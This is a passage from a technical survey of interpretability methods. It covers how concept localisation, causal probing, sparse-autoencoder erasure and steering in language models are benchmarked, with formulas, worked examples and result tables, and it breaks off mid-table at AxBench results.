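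*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, includes RAVEL's country, continent and language attributes. Half the prompts are about the swapped attribute, so the answer should change, and half are about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. The score is the share of prompts with the correct outcome. The table shows each method's score at its best layer.

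| Method | Gemma 2 2B: continent | country | language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mask over neurons | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Mask over SAE features | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mask over PCA components | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Full copy | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

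SAE features were no better overall than plain neurons, and for country in Gemma they did slightly worse than copying everything. Copying everything scored 0.62 for continent, so the floor isn't always 0.5. This is probably because some pairs of cities share an answer. If both cities are in Asia, the model gives the right continent whether or not the swap did anything. The full-copy row is therefore a safer baseline than the theoretical 0.5.

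DAS has an advantage over an SAE because it is trained directly on the test's own measure, while the SAE learns without labels. The comparison is therefore not a fair contest, but DAS is a useful reference. If DAS can separate two attributes on new cities and an SAE can't, then the attributes are at least partly separable in the model's activations, and the problem is in the SAE or in how its features were chosen.

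Newer methods have narrowed the gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which summarises a competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from methods that transform the activations nonlinearly. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into local regions without using labels. Its method consistently beat the other unsupervised methods on the tasks tested, including this one, and was often competitive with supervised ones. But DAS still beat the method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) on all six combinations of model and attribute, although that method beat the other published methods on five of the six.

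Anyone who trains a subspace for both goals must also decide how much weight to give each. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tries to isolate a city's language from five other attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, and trains on five examples about language for every one about another attribute. A different ratio would favour a different balance of Cause and Iso, so two multi-task results are comparable only if their weightings are similar.

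### When one attribute entails another

Some off-target changes are correct. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so an edit that changes the country but leaves the continent as Europe puts the model in a contradictory state. Yet Iso is higher for that edit than for one that also changes the continent. If a country edit correctly changes the continent and time zone but leaves language, latitude and longitude alone, two of the five other attributes have changed, so Iso is 0.6 and Disentangle can't exceed 0.8.

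With MIB's three attributes, the maximum score for a consistent country edit is even lower. If the off-target prompts divide evenly between continent and language, an edit that correctly changes the continent along with the country loses a quarter of all the points, so it can score at most 0.75. This may be part of why country was the hardest attribute for DAS in both models.

Changing the continent but keeping the country also creates a contradiction, since Paris can't be in both Asia and France. But this case has no single right answer to check, because "Asia" doesn't determine which country should replace France.

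Whether this counts against the score depends on what a researcher wants to know. Multi-task DAS reached an Iso of 0.83 and a Cause of 0.66 for country on new cities. Fully consistent edits would allow an Iso of only 0.6, so the result is evidence that Llama 2 stores the country somewhat separately from the attributes that follow from it. If the goal is to make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city, the same result is a partial failure. The average can't serve both purposes, but a table showing how often each edit changes each answer can, provided the researcher marks in advance which changes should follow.

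Huang and colleagues published such tables for cities. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. Part of this effect follows from how the answer is written, because many time-zone answers have the form "Asia/Shanghai". Country–language and latitude–longitude also stayed entangled. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the entanglement comes more from the model than from any one method. Language and continent could be separated.

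Verb forms are an extreme case of attributes that are hard to separate. Someone who knows that the past tense is "expanded" can work out "expand" and "expands", so a feature that supplies the past tense of an unfamiliar verb can hardly avoid supplying its other forms. Ordinary DAS changed both forms together and multi-task DAS hardly changed either, as one would expect if there were little to separate.

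Feature absorption is also more likely when one attribute entails another. If an SAE's feature for India has absorbed "Asia", swapping the "Asia" feature alone will fail for Indian cities, even though the swap appears to work everywhere else.

### Changing or erasing a property in causal probing

Causal probing uses a probe to edit a property in a model's activations, then checks how the model's behaviour changes. How far the conclusion can be trusted depends on how thoroughly the edit changes that property and how well it leaves others alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both.

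The researchers tested BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on filling the gap in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should agree with "boy", so the target property is whether the subject is singular or plural. The property to protect is whether the other noun, "keys", is singular or plural. To judge each edit, they trained separate validation probes on different data, in which whether one noun was singular or plural didn't depend on the other. Otherwise a probe for one noun could have relied partly on the other.

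A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property. The distance δ between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. When an edit tries to turn singular into plural, the goal is a probability of 1 for plural, and

edit completeness = 1 − δ(after, goal)

When an edit tries to erase the property, the goal is equal probabilities for all k possible values, and

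edit completeness = 1 − δ(after, equal probabilities) × k / (k − 1)

For every other property,

edit selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m

where m is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. Canby and colleagues call these simply completeness and selectivity, but they differ from DCI completeness and from probe selectivity. Their combined score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two.

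Suppose the probe gives "boy" a 0.9 probability of being plural after an edit. Edit completeness is then 0.9. For "keys", the probability of plural falls from 0.95 to 0.76, a distance of 0.19 out of a possible 0.95, so edit selectivity is 1 − 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.8. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.85. If the aim had been to erase the number of "boy" and the probe still gave one value a probability of 0.7, which is 0.2 above an even split, edit completeness would be 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

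The harmonic mean avoids a problem with RAVEL's average, which gives a score of 0.5 to an edit that does nothing. Such an edit has an edit completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0. If RAVEL used the harmonic mean, the score for multi-task DAS on new verbs would drop from 0.495 to 0.16.

The table shows the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Type of edit | Edit completeness | Edit selectivity | Reliability |
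|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | replaces, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | replaces, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same linear classifiers. INLP removes the part of the activations that the classifiers use, while AlterRep pushes the activations to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries. Replacement worked far better than removal. One possible explanation is that INLP leaves the property mostly intact. Another, suggested by Canby and colleagues, is that the validation probes are unreliable on erased activations. No English sentence has a subject whose number has been erased, so the probes were never trained on such activations, and their confident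 predictions may be poor evidence of what the activations still contain. This ambiguity affects low scores for erasure but not for replacement.

The ranking also changed with depth. The three nonlinear methods, which adjust the activations until a small neural network changes its prediction, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9. AlterRep was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer, so evidence that a property lies along a simple direction in the last layers may not apply to the middle layers.

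The validation probes only measure what can be decoded from the activations, so the researchers also checked BERT's choice of verb form. Before editing, BERT was right 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this to almost zero at most edit strengths, as expected if the model now treats singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on the verb form.

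*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B Instruct and the small Pythia-70M. Its new method, HDMI, had perfect edit completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the grammatical tests. Its remaining weakness was edit selectivity, and on one test FGSM preserved the other property better.

### Erasing a concept from an SAE

Replacing a concept can succeed even if the researcher has found only a few of the features that represent it, because changing those strongly may be enough to change the model's answer. Setting features to zero is a stricter test, since the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all of them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests based on this idea, and SAEBench later adopted both.

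**Spurious-correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it came to rely on gender as well as profession. To find the SAE features for gender, they trained a probe for gender and gave each feature the score

(d·p) × (mean activation for one gender − mean activation for the other)

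where d is the feature's direction and p the probe's weights. They set the n features with the largest absolute scores to zero and tested the biased classifier on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. The result is

removal score = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the best is 0.90, the score is 0.5. Removing gender features that also carried profession would hurt the classifier, so the test penalises both incomplete removal and damage to the concept that should stay.

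**Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** doesn't need two correlated concepts. It takes several classes of the same kind, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and trains a probe for each. Then it sets the features most important for one class to zero and records how much accuracy every probe loses:

TPP = average loss for the class whose features were zeroed − average loss for the other classes

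If zeroing the attorney features lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.25 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, this class contributes 0.22. Both tests measure what linear probes can still detect in the SAE's output, without having the language model generate text. This makes them fast, but they don't directly measure the model's behaviour.

SAEBench found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests at the usual levels of sparsity. Most other designs got worse at removing spurious correlations as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues think feature splitting causes the decline, because a concept spread over more features is harder to erase by zeroing 20 of them. The decline persisted when they zeroed more features in the larger SAEs.

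Chanin's 2026 audit casts doubt on such comparisons. On the Gemma Scope SAE, zeroing 10 features removed only 17% of the spurious correlation. TPP with 50 features was 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole score, for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. In the 2024 study, however, both scores rose on average during training. That study zeroed at most 50 features, worked on a different layer and trained its SAEs for much less time. Any of these differences could matter, although Chanin also saw TPP decline with 50 features.

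The results were worse on the artificial data that Chanin also used to check sparse probing. With 10 features, TPP scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Spurious-correlation removal did better, at 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, the correlation for spurious-correlation removal was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

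Zeroing a fixed number of features may be part of the problem. If a perfect SAE represents gender with a single feature, zeroing ten features erases gender and nine other concepts, some of which the classifier may need to recognise a nurse, whereas an SAE that spreads gender across ten features loses only gender. The test can therefore penalise an SAE for having a one-to-one match between features and concepts, which the test was designed to reward.

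## Does a feature that reads a concept cleanly also steer it cleanly?

A feature that reads a concept cleanly often does not steer it cleanly, even when the concepts are simple and the labels are perfect. Mueller and colleagues measured how well features could read four known concepts, then steered with the best ones and measured the effect on all four.

### The four-concept study

The sentences came from the grammar described earlier, in which each concept has two to four possible values:

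- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is a positive sentence about science in the active voice and present tense. To imitate correlations in ordinary text, the researchers also trained SAEs on sets in which science sentences were positive more often than chance, with correlations up to 1. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences.

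The experiments used several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. These included the standard ReLU kind and Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences, which in theory gives them a better chance of recovering the true concepts.

Every kind of SAE scored high on the DCI-ES measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features carried information about one concept, but each concept was split over several features. As a probe was given more features, its performance generally levelled off at about ten. The mean correlation coefficient was also well below its maximum. Ordinary linear probes beat the SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9.

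These scores suggested that steering would be clean. Mueller and colleagues expected any failures to come from features too weak to change their own concept, since each represented only part of it. They did not expect features to change other concepts.

### Steering selectivity and concept independence

For each concept value, such as past tense, the researchers picked the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly. They set that feature to five times its highest activation in training and ran the later layers. Probes on the last layer then measured how much the log-odds of each concept value changed. The results form a matrix S, where Sᵢⱼ is the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the feature for value i.

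Two ratios summarise the matrix:

steering selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

concept independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Selectivity sums across a row to measure how much a feature changes other concepts. Independence sums down a column to measure how much other features change this concept. Both sums leave out i itself and the other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more past-tense necessarily makes it less present-tense.

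Suppose steering three features gives these changes in log-odds:

| Feature steered | Past tense | Passive voice | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Passive voice | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Science | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The past-tense feature has a selectivity of 4 / (1 + 1) = 2, and the other two features have selectivities of 3/3 = 1 and 2/2 = 1. Passive voice has an independence of 3 / (1 + 0) = 3, because the other features hardly affect it. Past tense has an independence of only 4 / (2 + 2) = 1, because both of the other features shift the tense. A feature can therefore change other concepts even when other features hardly affect its own concept.

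Neither ratio has an upper limit. If the past-tense feature changed the other two concepts by only 0.01 each, its selectivity would be 200, and with no off-target change it would be infinite. An average over features can therefore depend heavily on one very clean feature. The target's share of the total change is easier to interpret. For a selectivity of s, this share is s / (1 + s), so a selectivity of 2 means that two thirds of the measured change was in the target.

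Adding concepts to the test can lower the ratios but not raise them. If a fourth concept were added to the example and the past-tense feature changed it by 2, the feature's selectivity would fall from 2 to 1, although the feature would be the same. Mueller and colleagues' matrix has 11 values, so each denominator contains between seven and nine terms, and a feature that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. In a study with two binary concepts, each denominator would contain two terms, and such a feature would score 0.5.

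The ratios also ignore the size of the effect. A feature that moves its target by 0.04 and two other concepts by 0.01 each is useless for steering, but it has the same selectivity as one that moves them by 4, 1 and 1. The diagonal of the matrix, which gives each feature's effect on its target, therefore needs to be reported too.

### Low selectivity despite high disentanglement

The table gives the average scores, with the best single feature or concept in brackets. "Correlation" is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

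| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
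| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering generally raised the intended concept, but at the low correlation, mean selectivity was only between 0.25 and 0.84. When the selectivity denominator includes eight other values, a score of 0.25 means that those values moved half as much as the target on average, and the target accounted for 20% of the total change. At 0.84, the other values moved about 15% as much as the target on average, and the target accounted for 46% of the change.

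Correlated training data don't explain the problem, because mean selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. The choice of SAE mattered more, and Top-K SAEs were the most selective on average in both models.

The probes are a less likely cause, at least on ordinary sentences, because each one identified its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others. However, steering set features to five times their highest activation, which is far outside anything the probes saw in training, so their readings may be less reliable there, as with the erased activations in causal probing. The published selectivity scores all come from this one strength, and a weaker edit might have been more selective or might just have had less effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering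 direction may stay the same as the strength grows, while concepts that overlap with it can change.

Four concepts in artificial sentences are also a very small test. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports steering with directions for mathematical concepts. On prompts that involved no particular concept, steering moved the intended concept the right way for 48 of 53 concepts in R1-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The researchers also steered with a broad concept on texts about a narrower one, and ranked 136 concepts by how much they changed. The steered concept changed more than the average related concept, but its median rank was between 17th and 48th. Checking only whether the intended concept increased would not have shown that other concepts often changed more.

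### Why features that don't interact can still change several concepts

One possible explanation for poor selectivity is that features interfere with each other inside the network. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once. If the features don't interact, their effects on any concept should add up:

change from steering both = change from steering the first alone + change from steering the second alone

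In the example matrix, the past-tense feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 4 and the passive-voice feature raises them by 2. Steering both should raise them by 6. A result of 9 or 3 would mean one feature changed the effect of the other.

The researchers compared predicted and actual changes for science and positive sentiment, using strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 24 combinations of model, SAE, training correlation and concept. They call such features disjoint. R² is a fairly coarse check because the largest effects dominate it, so it could miss a small interaction at low strength. But the results show no sign of interactions large enough to explain the low selectivity.

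The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Suppose a probe reads past tense along a direction w, and two features write along d₁ and d₂. If the layers in between act roughly linearly, steering with strengths α₁ and α₂ changes the reading by

α₁(w·d₁) + α₂(w·d₂)

This is a sum of two separate effects whatever the dot products are, so the additivity test succeeds. Additivity rules out an extra term that depends on both strengths together, such as one containing α₁α₂, but either feature could still overlap with a concept it isn't supposed to affect. The second feature leaves past tense unchanged only if w·d₂ is zero.

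Additivity is still useful because it makes unwanted changes predictable and sometimes correctable. Suppose the effects in the example matrix also scale with strength. To make a sentence passive without changing its tense, a researcher could steer the passive-voice feature at full strength and the past-tense feature at −0.5. The change in tense is then 2 − 2 = 0, and passive voice rises by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Science also rises by 0.5, which would need a separate correction.

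*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a correction of this kind for steering a model towards particular human values. The correction puts the dot products between the steering directions in a matrix and uses its inverse to adjust the strengths. For two directions of length one with a dot product of 0.4, strengths of 1.19 and −0.48 give a change of 1 along the first and 0 along the second.

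According to the paper, such overlap is a main source of unwanted changes when steering adds a direction to the activations, and the correction measurably reduced them. The correction can't remove changes that come from nonlinear computation in later layers or that occur along directions outside the chosen set.

### Why the best detector can be a poor control

A direction can also detect a concept well for reasons unrelated to how the model uses the concept. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron's activation is only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first neuron, so the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept has the direction (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second neuron's activation,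 which the concept never does, and later layers might respond to that change.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a series of directions between the two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length one

Here Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations among examples with the same label, which describes the noise. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for noise, as the detector in the example does. When λ is very large, the direction is the difference of means. The researchers compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction would do better only because it was applied more strongly.

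For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detection direction was. The difference of means detected the concepts with an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best detectors. The best directions for detection and steering also differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

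How well a good detector steers depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. The in-between direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched, so it may partly reflect the choice of texts.

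SAEs avoid part of this problem because they read with one set of weights and write with another. But an SAE can still learn a direction that the model doesn't use to produce the behaviour a researcher wants. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two directions that each distinguished fake from real cases with an AUC of about 1. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.11, and their similarities to the direction used to change the model's behaviour were 0.12 and −0.06. Many different directions can detect the same thing, so near-perfect detection is little help in choosing which one to steer along. One of the two was a difference of means, so that method doesn't guarantee a good steering direction either.

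### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues found a similar division among SAE features. Input features respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, while output features have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. The "primary" and "hair" features described earlier are examples of the two kinds.

Both of their scores use the list of promoted tokens mentioned earlier, which has 20 entries. To make it, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into token scores, a technique known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions:

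P = (1 − r / V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is close to the gain in probability. The output score was 0.000005 for the "primary" feature and 0.81 for the "hair" feature.

The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both. A few features scored high on both, but these weren't always good for steering. One feature whose list began with forms of "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", as though "contact" had just appeared in the text.

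The scores may exaggerate how separate the two roles are. The input score requires a feature to read and promote the same tokens, so a feature that detects "San" perfectly but promotes "Francisco" would score zero. Late layers prepare the next token, which usually differs from the current one, so low input scores are expected there. A low input score is therefore not evidence that a feature fails to read any concept.

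### Do SAEs with clearer features steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole SAEs to see whether those that read concepts better also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a form of detection scoring, based on how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a feature.

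They measured steering with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

To compare the two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

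τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The result was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, this would mean that the SAE with clearer features also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token. It was −0.22 among SAEs with about 520 active, though this could easily be due to chance.

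Wang and colleagues suspected that features with no useful effect were obscuring the relationship, so they selected features that strongly affected the model's next-token predictions. Their selection score starts from the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

They compute C with and without steering, and keep the features that change it most in either direction. If the probabilities of the two most likely tokens rise from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.6 and 0.3, C falls from 1.04 to 0.86. They interpret a fall in C as greater confidence, but C can also be high when the model is almost certain of the next token. For example, C is 3.46 when the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.001. This doesn't affect which features they keep, because they ignore the direction of the change.

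After selection, τ was −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the features that steer best. Their measurement supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable SAE's steering score from 0.2 to 0.4 and a less interpretable one's from 0.1 to 0.2. Both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, yet the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. The measurement also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a particular feature with a good description will steer well.

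### The same feature can have different effects in different contexts

Both AxBench and the four-concept matrix average a feature's effect over many texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined each text separately. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed. This gave one long list of changes per context. If v₁, v₂ and so on are these lists rescaled to length one, their agreement is

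C_ray = average of vᵢ·vⱼ over all pairs of different contexts

A score of 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction, as a simple control should. If the effects are unrelated, the score is near 0. Further tests check for other patterns, such as effects that fall along a few shared directions.

One study examined features of three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. It selected one group using the RAVEL task of changing a city's country, and tested those that were active in enough contexts. Very few of the tested features had a single stable effect.

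| SAE | Features tested | One stable direction | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Most of the remaining features had diffuse effects or fit none of the patterns. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

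A second group of features supported tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing nine of these features from the Top-K SAE cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. However, across all the copying and rule-following tasks, only three of 239 selections had a single stable direction. This makes sense for copying, because the same operation has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

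The test behind these figures is stricter than most steering requires, because a feature could lower the score of "France" by the same amount in every context and still fail if the scores of other tokens changed differently each time. The researchers also removed features instead of strengthening them, and they studied only one layer of one model. Still, the results show why a feature's average effect may not predict what it will do in a particular sentence. They are also consistent with the additivity result, since two features' average effects can be additive even if each feature's effect varies between sentences.

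### Choosing features by what they do

Poor steering results may come from picking the wrong features, even when an SAE contains others that steer well. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in each generated text roughly doubled, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing features at random had no such effect. Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the output score and this test use the same list of tokens. The researchers therefore also ran AxBench on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

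| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering brought SAEs close to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on labelled examples, but asking the model to include the concept worked much better than either. The filtered scores were about three times the original ones, but compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run, they were 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The comparison with other methods also somewhat favours SAEs, because filtering drops concepts whose features have weak effects, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

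Wang and colleagues' selection score raised average AxBench steering scores more than the output score did. Across their three models, the averages were 0.13 to 0.17 without selection, 0.23 to 0.29 with the output score, and 0.29 to 0.40 with their method. They tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may have favoured results that were high by chance.

Better tests of reading can also find good controls. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active and counted the feature as present if this exceeded a threshold. They scored the match with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is:

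calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

c = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a fixed reference share, which they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so each false positive counts ten times as much as a missed post.

With features chosen this way, steering matched the LoRA result from AxBench on several of the forums. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This suggests that some apparent steering failures happened because the features were mislabelled. Steering with a mislabelled feature won't produce the described concept, even if the feature controls something else well.

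The comparison with LoRA favors SAE steering, because the tags were mostly common topics and the researchers tuned the strength for each feature separately. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on standard feature descriptions, so the tags may have been easier. But SAE steering nearly matched prompting at including the concept in the output, and easier tags can't fully explain why the gap narrowed.

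Selection can also miss useful features when a concept is split across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest activation-based scores were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests selecting them too.

All of these methods make it easier to change the target concept, but AxBench doesn't measure whether other concepts change too. When Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the target instead of by correlation, the effects were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. They attribute this to the selection method, which rewards a large effect on the target and doesn't penalize changes to anything else. Selecting features that steer cleanly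 would require measuring both the effect on the target and the changes to other concepts, so it would need labels for the concepts that should stay the same.

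## How are side effects that no concept list names measured?

Steering selectivity measures side effects only on the concepts included in the test. In the four-concept study, a passive-voice feature that didn't affect tense, sentiment or domain would have scored perfectly even if steering it also made the model repeat itself or misstate the capital of France. Researchers look for such damage by checking the quality of the steered model's output, its results on unrelated tests, and which other internal features change during steering.

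### Perplexity and capability tests

The cheapest check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. If steering lowers each probability to 0.20, perplexity rises to 5. Fereidouni and colleagues used increases in perplexity to compare ways of removing a concept. Their own method, which partially suppresses features instead of switching them off, raised perplexity the least and still removed the concept effectively.

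Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it may rise very little even when steering seriously damages a rare skill. If steering made one token in 100 ten times less likely and left the rest unchanged, perplexity would rise only from 4 to 4.09.

Capability tests measure lost knowledge and skills directly. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20 and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on a medical test. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), steering improved a target behaviour but also weakened unrelated capabilities.

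### AxBench's combined score

A steered answer can be fluent and full of the intended concept but useless to the person who asked. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, designed their score to penalise this. They took 500 concepts from SAE feature descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the steered model answered ten everyday instructions at 14 strengths. Half of the instructions served to choose the best strength and the other half to score it. The score, introduced earlier, is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept (c), relating to the instruction (i) and fluency (f):

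score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Suppose the instruction asks for a soup recipe and the steered concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A fluent essay about the bridge is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. A good recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores 0, because steering has failed. A good recipe that mentions the bridge awkwardly might be rated 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5.

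The table shows results averaged over the four layers. ReFT-r1 is a single direction trained both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
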